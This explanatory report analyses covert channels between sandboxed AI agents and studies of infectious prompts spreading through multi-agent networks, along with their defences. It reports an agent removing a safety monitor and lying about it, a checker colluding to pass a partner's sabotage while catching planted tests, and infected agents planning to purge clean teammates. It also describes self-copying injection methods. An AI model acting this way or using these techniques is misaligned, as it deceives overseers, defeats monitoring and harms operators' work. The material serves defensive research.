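Expiry doesn't help against coordination, which may need very little information. Suppose an agent that writes code colludes with one that checks it for sabotage. The checker has to catch the tests its operators plant but let real attacks through, so it only needs a single bit meaning "this one is real". Niranjan Deshpande and David Africa built a demonstration along these lines with two models on one inference server, the program that runs a model for many users at once. Tom's Hardware's *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors* reports that the colluding checker let all 354 of its partner's attacks through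 and still caught about as many planted tests as an honest one. The researchers call the demonstration "quite contrived" and had given the models the protocol in advance.

Agents that have already agreed on a code can coordinate with fewer bits. Choosing one of eight prearranged plans takes three bits, which they can send in five minutes at 0.01 bits per second. Agents that have never communicated must first find a common code, which is much harder at that speed. Copies of one model might think of the same code independently, but the October tests are poor evidence for this because OpenAI usually supplied the protocol.

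### Remedies and their costs

**Dedicated hosts.** Giving each agent its own physical machine removes the processor, memory and local disk as channels between agents. This is expensive because each machine would sit idle while its agent waits for a model to respond, which is much of the time. If one host can run 50 agents, a fleet of 20,000 agents needs 400 shared hosts or 20,000 dedicated ones. An operator could save money by reserving dedicated hosts for agents that hold secrets or check other agents' work.

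Even then, the agents may still share a network, storage and the server that runs the model. Deshpande and Africa's channels were in the model server, so running the sandboxes on separate hosts would not have affected them. The two researchers recommend running a monitor and the agent it watches on separate instances of the server, and keeping each user's cached data separate. The server software they used already includes fixes for both channels, but operators have to turn the fixes on, which may slow the server.

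Noam Brown of OpenAI has pointed out that even computers with no data connection can signal to each other when placed side by side, because one can heat up and the other has temperature sensors. Most operators therefore have reason not to call their separation complete, but such channels are too slow to justify housing the machines in more distant buildings.

**Removing shared writable services** would have stopped the July message board. It also closes the fastest channels, since a service that stores files can carry megabytes. As with preinstalled packages, the drawback is that agents have only what the operator expected them to need. OpenAI's offline web applies this remedy on a large scale. Its certificate store shows that a service can carry signals even if nobody meant agents to write to it, so operators also have to check what a service retains between requests.

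The logging and authentication services are harder to give up, because operators need them to run the fleet and see what agents do. An operator can make logging one-way, letting agents write to it but never read from it, but authentication can't be one-way because it has to send an answer back.

Stricter isolation has already been expensive for OpenAI, which says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The Vanguard USA reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, expects heavy overhead from cutting whole AI data centres off from outside networks.

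**Added noise.** An operator can run extra work on the host or vary how long operations take, so that the receiving agent misreads some of the bits. If it misreads each bit with probability *p*, information theory gives the share of the capacity that remains as

*C* = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Bits misread | Capacity left | Shortest time to send a 256-bit key at 1 bit per second |
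|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 minutes |
| 10% | 53% | 8 minutes |
| 25% | 19% | 23 minutes |
| 40% | 3% | 2.4 hours |
| 50% | 0% | Never |

Noise slows a covert channel but closes it only when the receiver does no better than chance, because the sender can repeat each bit to make up for errors. Pushing the receiver's accuracy close to 50% per bit usually slows legitimate work too.

Ordinary traffic already adds some noise to these channels. When Deshpande and Africa replayed real traffic on their server at a tenth of its normal speed, the accuracy of one channel fell from 100% to 39%. The other was still 90% accurate at half speed and 49% at full speed. This noise doesn't protect an operator when the server is quiet.

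**Scheduling.** Two agents can signal through a processor only while they are on the same host. If the operator moves agents to new hosts every hour, a channel of 0.01 bits per second can carry at most 36 bits between any two agents before they are separated. But moving also exposes each agent to more others. With ten agents on a host, an agent that stays there can signal to nine others, while one that moves every hour may share a host with more than 200 in a day. Moving agents therefore protects long secrets fairly well but could make it easier for a short signal to spread.

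The operator could instead group agents by project, so that a leak stays within the project. This suits a cloud company with many customers, but not a coder and a reviewer who work on the same project and need to be kept apart. The operator could also run one agent at a time and clear the shared hardware between turns, but this slows everyone's work.

**Monitoring.** OpenAI has also added checks to its monitors for agents that try to collaborate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. An agent's written plans may reveal a channel that leaves no trace in network traffic. However, OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent running GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the July incident that "we should not rely on sandboxing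 alone" to contain highly capable models.

These remedies work best in combination. If the few agents that hold secrets ran on dedicated hosts, keys expired within an hour and there were no writable services, an attacker could steal little through a slow channel, although two colluding agents could still exchange a few bits. This setup would cost much less than giving every agent a separate machine.

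### A test for both sides

To settle the dispute, the two sides would first have to agree on how useful the environment must be, because an agent that does nothing is easy to isolate. They might require agents to complete, say, 95% as many coding tasks as in an ordinary set-up, at no more than twice the cost.

An outside team could then give one agent a random 20-bit number and ask an agent in another sandbox to report it. A guess has about a one in a million chance of being right, so even one correct answer would be strong evidence of a channel. The time the transfer took would also give a rough measure of the channel's capacity.

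The team should repeat this with different amounts of help. Some pairs would get a working protocol, some would learn only which resource they share, and some would get only the request to communicate. In a last group, the agents would get an ordinary task and no request to communicate, but one would have a number that would help the other. The results from that group would show whether agents look for channels unprompted, which OpenAI's October tests mostly leave open.

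Each group should run in three set-ups: on a shared host, on separate hosts, and on separate hosts with separate model servers and no common services. If the channels disappear in the third set-up and the agents still meet the standard for useful work, the first view is right and the remaining disagreement is about money. If agents without a protocol keep finding channels in every set-up that meets the standard, the second view is right.

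Finding no leak would be less conclusive than finding one. If 300 pairs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 200 successful pairs among 20,000. The result would also apply only to the models tested, and OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about yet. The evidence it requires before training or testing goes ahead includes attacks by its strongest models. But its own staff run these tests on its own environment, and Mickens notes that companies have an understandable reason not to publish the details of their sandboxes. An outside team could check the sandboxes under a confidentiality agreement.

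No test of this kind can prove that two agents are completely separate, but one could support a more limited claim, such as that they can exchange no more than 30 bits during a run. An operator could use that figure to decide how long a key should last and which agents need their own machines.

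## How far can one compromised agent's influence spread?

Operators who can't fully separate their agents need to know how much damage one compromised agent can do. Several papers warn that it can contaminate a whole network. In the branching-ratio model, this happens only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Researchers have looked for such spread in networks of 6 to a million agents. They call a compromised agent "infected".

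### One image and a million agents

The most dramatic result comes from *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, February 2024), which simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text. In each round, the program paired the agents at random and made one agent in each pair the questioner. The questioner picked an image from its album, wrote a question about it, and sent both to its partner, which saved the image in its own album.

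The researchers placed one altered image in one agent's album. They had designed the image so that a questioner would pick it regardless of the planned topic and both agents would produce harmful text on seeing it. An agent counted as infected if it held the image and produced such text. Nearly all of the million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds.

Gu and colleagues also described the spread with an equation. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a questioner with the image infects a partner without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in any one round. Then

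d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term counts new infections. A chat can spread the image only if the questioner has it and the partner doesn't. This is true of a share *c*(1 − *c*) of chats, and there is one chat for every two agents. The second term counts recoveries.

Early in an outbreak, a carrier infects β/2 others per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so its branching ratio is β/(2γ). If this ratio is above 1, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β; otherwise, the share falls to zero. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the ratio is 4 and 75% of the agents end up carrying the image. If γ rises to 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 and the image disappears.

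A larger network offers little protection, because the number of infected agents grows exponentially at first. If every contact spreads the infection and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

Agents in the simulation recovered when new images eventually pushed the altered one out of their albums, which held a fixed number of images. Larger albums made recovery slower. Gu and colleagues pointed out that any defence that brings β down to 2γ or less will stop the spread, but they left open how to build one.

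The set-up strongly favoured the attacker. All the agents used the same model, and any two of them could meet. The program also copied the image perfectly, so the attacker didn't have to get an agent to pass it on.

### Text that agents copy

In October 2024, Lee and Tiwari tried the same idea with text in *Prompt Infection*. They planted an instruction that also told each agent to copy the entire instruction into its output, so that the next agent would receive it. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

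In one set of tests, the agents worked in sequence. The first read an email, PDF or web page containing the planted text, and later ones, such as a summariser and an editor, refined the result. An attack usually counted as successful if the last agent gave the user malicious output without revealing the planted text. Data theft required at least three agents with different tools to cooperate.

The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages than when all agents saw the full history. If one agent failed to copy the text, the attack spread no further. An instruction that didn't ask agents to copy it rarely got past the second agent.

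GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the planted text. But when GPT-4o did follow the text, it copied it more accurately and carried out the malicious task more reliably.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. One agent began with its system instructions replaced by the infectious text. Before each reply, an agent retrieved the three memories with the best combined score for importance, relevance and recency. When the text manipulated the importance score, it infected all agents in a town of 10 by turn 4.7 on average, and all agents in a town of 50 by about turn 11. Without this manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

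The contrast suggests that how far an instruction spreads can depend as much on what an agent remembers as on what it believes. An agent may accept an instruction but not pass it on if other memories have crowded it out by the next conversation.

### A coding team with one infected member

The picture is less alarming with newer models and more realistic work. In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL studied ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on once it adopts them.

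In the first setting, six agents worked on a software project for 30 turns each. They shared a sandbox, took jobs from a queue, sent each other messages and kept private memory files. One agent, whose only tool was messaging, started with a system prompt that contained an ideology and a drive to spread it.

Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were the global dominance of one country, in three national versions, and the rule of AI over humans. The researchers had another model rewrite the prompts over several generations and kept those that spread best. An idea that arose by chance would therefore probably spread less than these did.

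At the end, a model read each agent's memory file and scored how strongly it promoted the ideology, from 0 to 3. Only a 3 counted as infection, a strict standard that can miss cases. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 agents didn't save the AI welfare idea to memory, apparently because they used the file badly rather than because they resisted the idea.

The harmless ideas spread among agents running on nearly every model. The idea of AI rule spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one run, Claude Haiku agents neglected their project and instead wrote software for translating whale calls. Agents that weren't compromised at the start told others about the new project. The agents also planned to contact whale researchers but had no email.

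In a second layout, the infected agent could reach only one teammate, which could reach everyone else. Few agents adopted the ideology, because it usually failed to spread from that teammate to the rest. However, the researchers had selected the wording of the texts in the first layout, where the infected agent could message everyone directly. They hadn't selected it for how well it spread through a second agent, so the result doesn't show that spread must weaken with distance.

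### Collusion against the remaining clean agents

More worryingly, when the harmful ideologies spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents, the infected agents discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined them. Sometimes the original infected agent suggested this to a clean one, and sometimes two agents that had started out clean planned it together. In one run, an agent told a teammate to isolate a third agent that hadn't responded, and to ignore or overwrite whatever it wrote.

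This is collusion, and it could make an outbreak harder to stop because infected agents may shut out the one agent that would have reported the problem or finished the work.

The agents talked about harm much more than they caused it. They went as far as probing the cloud service that hosted their sandbox in only 1 of 20 trials, though they more often created files to preserve the ideology. Much of their writing read like science fiction, so some of it may have been closer to role-play than to a settled plan. But the operator of a real project would have lost the agents' work either way.

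### Strangers with no memory of each other

Agents that belong to different people may meet only once and forget the conversation. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a simple model of this in which every agent has its own sandbox. Two agents become active, take ten turns each and may exchange messages. The program then erases their conversations and keeps only their files.

One of these files holds the agent's personality and instructions. The agent can edit this file, and the harness, like OpenClaw, inserts it into the system prompt each time the agent wakes up.

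For this setting, the researchers developed four texts that each asked for an action. The mildest was creating a file advertising a digital currency, and the most harmful were deleting a user's files and running an installation script from an unknown source. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained the text and would probably lead it to spread the text again. After the first agent, the results depended heavily on where an infected agent had stored the text.

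| Where the text is stored | Share of infected agents | Infects the next agent | Fails to pass the text on | Next agent doesn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most agents stayed compromised after a context reset because the harness reloaded the text from the instruction file at the start of the next session. When the text was in another file, agents often overlooked or dismissed it. For a reset to work, operators therefore also need to restore the instruction file or prevent the agent from editing it.

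Across both rows, an infected agent passed the infection to its next contact about 50% of the time. For the outbreak to grow, each infected agent would therefore have to meet more than two clean agents on average, or about six if it could store the text only in an ordinary file.

Apart from a small drop at the second hop, the infection rate stayed fairly constant, and all four texts survived 20 hops in a simplified version of the test. But at every hop, the researchers divided a full batch of new targets among whichever agents were infected, so the result doesn't show that a single line of agents would usually carry a text that far. If each agent had met only one other, the chance of a text lasting ten hops would have been 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

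### Texts that change as they spread

Ideologies spread less reliably than actions. When agents put a message in their own words, or merged it with their existing helpful personality, they often made it milder. A text about American dominance turned into a document about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. Another, promoting AI supremacy, turned into an agent's offer to write monitoring scripts while it waited for human instructions.

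These diluted texts still spread about as well as before, so counting infected agents can greatly overstate the harm. Texts that agents copied word for word kept their original meaning longer, much as the image in *Agent Smith* did.

Copying errors can also help a text spread. After 20 hops, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared some of the altered versions with the originals and found a few that infected new agents more often. They had removed the agents' other files to make the changes easier to track, so it is unclear whether these versions would still have an advantage if the agents kept those files.

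### Warnings, work and distrust

A short warning about self-spreading instructions stopped all four action texts. The researchers then tried to develop new texts that would get past the warning. After more than 150 attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, none had spread beyond the first new agent, and the best reached that agent only about 5% of the time. Some warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to remove the text from its instruction file, so the warning raises the recovery rate as well as lowering the infection rate.

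The warning may work so well because these texts have to state openly that agents should pass them on. A subtler text, or one that persuades a model to ignore its instructions, might not trigger it. The researchers acknowledge that their search method was unlikely to find such texts.

Agents with a task spread the infectious texts less than idle agents did, mostly because infected agents turned to their task and failed to pass the text on. Telling agents that a message came from a social network also made them treat it with more suspicion.

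How easily an agent was infected depended heavily on its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the text even when the researchers placed it in Sonnet's own instruction file. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect with the action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a newer or more capable model is not necessarily safer. The researchers who found Sonnet completely immune were Anthropic staff testing their own company's model, though they reported that they had also tried to develop texts specifically against it.

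### Chains and hubs

The shape of a network affects how many chances a fault has to die out. In a chain, each agent along the way may refuse the message, forget it or reword it. If each contact passes the fault on half the time, the chance that all five contacts succeed and the fault reaches the sixth agent is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. However long the chain is, the expected number of infected agents stays below two, including the first.

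A compromised hub with 19 neighbours infects 9.5 of them on average. It reaches all of them directly, so none depends on another agent to pass the message along. Giving every agent in a chain the full message history has a similar effect, because a later agent can read the planted text even if the agent before it left it out. This fits Lee and Tiwari's finding that sharing the full history helped the attack.

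A chain of agents offers much less protection against an attacker who has planned for it. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) first tested two existing attacks that fooled single agents up to 76.7% of the time. Neither got any of three multi-agent systems to take a harmful action such as deleting a file. In LangManus, one of these systems, a misleading pop-up fooled the browser agent, but the system's chain-like design kept the harmful command from reaching the agent that managed files.

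The researchers then planted text that looked like an ordinary part of the job at every stage. The browser agent passed it to a supervisor, which passed it to a planner, which told the file manager to delete a file. Such planned attacks succeeded 40 to 78% of the time on the three systems, across five network shapes, and 85% of the time on two real applications. An attack counted as successful if it caused a harmful action, which can require compromising only the agents along one route.

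To choose that route, Liang and colleagues gave each agent a taint value from 0 (clean) to 1 (fully contaminated). In each round, an agent's new taint depends on the average taint of the agents that send it information:

*I* = (average taint of its senders)*ᵖ*

new taint = old taint + (1 − old taint) × *I*

The exponent *p* is greater than 1, which makes weak contamination count for less. In one illustration they set it to 1.4.

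In this model, if one of a coordinator's 19 workers is fully contaminated, the coordinator's taint after one round is (1/19)^1.4, or about 0.016, because the 18 clean reports dilute the bad one. If the coordinator is contaminated instead, every worker's taint rises to 1 in a single round, because workers receive messages only from the coordinator.

This model has two problems as a predictor of how far a fault will spread. It assumes the coordinator averages what it reads, but a real coordinator may act on a single alarming report because it is unusual. It also doesn't allow for recovery, so if the contaminated worker stays in place, the coordinator's taint passes 80% within 100 rounds, however many clean reports it receives. The model is better suited to finding an attacker's strongest route than to predicting whether an outbreak will end.

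### How false answers spread

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how influence spreads among agents that discuss a question over three rounds. Attackers control some of the agents and use them to argue for a wrong answer or a harmful action. *INFA-GUARD* cites *NetSafe* (Yu and colleagues, 2024), a study of network shapes, for the claim that even a small number of attackers can make a whole system fail.

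In tests with GPT-4o-mini and randomly linked agents, the share of agents behaving wrongly on commonsense questions rose from 36% after the first round to 59% after the third. On school mathematics problems, it rose only from 7% to 18%, perhaps because agents can check the working. With a larger Qwen model, the share behaving wrongly after attacks through malicious tools fell from 18% to 14% without any defence.

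Spread was also modest in bigger groups. Without a defence, the share rose from 15% to 21% among 20 agents and from 13% to 17% among 50. Three rounds are too few to tell where these numbers would level off. The attacks also started from a set of agents, so they don't directly test the claim about a single agent.

Zhou and colleagues also tested chains, stars and trees (hierarchies in which agents report upwards). They averaged their main results over the three shapes, so those results don't show whether hierarchies limit a faulty agent's influence better than other arrangements do.

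### Finding the attacker and the agents it persuaded

Several defences monitor the messages between agents. G-Safeguard (2025) treats the conversation as a graph, uses a neural network to look for unusual patterns, and cuts the links of agents it identifies as attackers. Zhou and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because agents that have already accepted a false claim will keep repeating it. In their tests, treating the persuaded agents as well as the attackers, rather than the attackers alone, reduced the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds by 30 percentage points in tool attacks and 11 in memory attacks.

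INFA-Guard examines each agent's latest reply, how it differs from the previous one, and the messages between neighbours. It separately estimates whether each agent is an attacker and whether it is infected, meaning that it gave good answers before others misled it. INFA-Guard replaces an attacker with a copy of an agent it classifies as clean. It keeps an infected agent in place but has a language model correct its reply, so that clean information can gradually return the agent to giving good answers.

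Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed two other defences in their study of how teams of agents cope with faulty members. Challenger lets agents question one another's answers, and Inspector adds an independent reviewer that corrects messages. The table shows the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds in Zhou and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | Challenger | Inspector | INFA-Guard |
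|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, commonsense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 45.9% | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answers, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 14.2% | 12.4% | 6.7% |
| Malicious tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 27.7% | 24.3% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 25.5% | 6.1% |

INFA-Guard did best or tied for best in every row and added less than 10% to the text processing, whereas Inspector more than tripled the text the models had to read. Results were less consistent with the Qwen model, where Challenger raised the share of agents misled by memory attacks from 44% to 54%, possibly because more argument gave the attackers more chances to persuade.

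Replacing an attacker is easy when all the agents answer the same question, as they did here. In the software team, replacing the coder with a copy of the reviewer would leave no agent to write code. Zhou and colleagues also don't report a false alarm rate, which matters in a large network. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of clean agents, it would raise about ten false alarms per round in a network of 1,000 agents with one attacker.

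INFA-Guard reduces false alarms by assuming that infection spreads only between neighbours. If an apparently infected agent is far from any other suspect in the graph, and the signs aren't getting stronger, it treats the agent as clean. This works only if the graph contains every link between agents. OpenAI's agents influenced each other through a package service that no planned graph would have included, so a guard using this rule might have dismissed real cases as false alarms.

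Other proposed defences have had less testing. Lee and Tiwari labelled agents' messages to distinguish them from the user's request. The label didn't stop the spread on its own but worked well with existing safeguards. Liang and colleagues report that an early prototype based on trust between agents blocked 94.8% of the spread from their planned attacks. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, and four changes to the system's design cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

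### The search for an outbreak on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network used by tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak, is the nearest thing to a field test. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million of its posts from before 19 March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign, filtered the rest by keywords, and used a model to look for attempts to spread instructions. This left about 2,000 posts by about 400 authors.

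In most clusters of similar posts, one or a few accounts had written nearly everything, so the attempts were less successful than they first looked. One text asked agents to post in a particular forum and to repeat the request in all their later posts. Some did, but seven accounts posting on the same schedule produced most of the activity. When those accounts stopped, the other agents soon stopped too.

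A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted somewhat longer after its main promoter slowed down. But people had also discovered it and may have told their agents to join in, so even this isn't clear evidence that agents persuaded one another.

The researchers got a similar result on their own copy of the site. They found posts that infected one agent, but the posts that agent then wrote never infected another. The agent's posts were vaguer than the originals and competed with many unrelated posts. One attack was a partial exception. It used ordinary malicious software to overwrite the agent's instruction file, and it spread one step about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers didn't test a second step.

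The Moltbook search looked for fairly explicit requests, so it could have missed subtler influence. It also covered public posts but not the agents' private files, where some agents may have saved instructions they hadn't acted on yet.

### When one agent is enough

One compromised agent can contaminate most of a network if the other agents keep its text intact, reload it after every reset, and meet enough new agents before anyone cleans them up. The simulations satisfy these conditions mostly because they were designed to. The spread died out when agents forgot the text, reworded it, continued with their own work or were warned. Operators can bring about several of these outcomes with little effort, so the claim that one agent can take over any large network is too strong.

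The attack on Hugging Face doesn't support the claim, because many of the agents that joined it already had the goal of getting the same information about the scorer, so nobody had to convert them.

But serious harm doesn't require a large outbreak. In the LangManus case, a few agents between a web page and a file manager were enough to delete a file. Papadopoulos and colleagues also note that when agents share a sandbox, an attacker who controls one can often control the machine without manipulating the others. A low branching ratio therefore suggests that an outbreak will stay small, but it is little help in predicting what the first few agents can do.

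No operator appears to have published the branching ratio for a working fleet, or how long a planted instruction survives in agents' files. An operator could estimate both by giving one agent a harmless marker with a request to pass it on, then counting how many other agents hold it a week later. If each carrier passes the marker to an average of 0.3 further agents, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 agents including the first. But a fleet that stops a clumsy marker could still spread a text that an attacker has spent weeks refining, so the operator would have to repeat the test with better texts and after every change of model.
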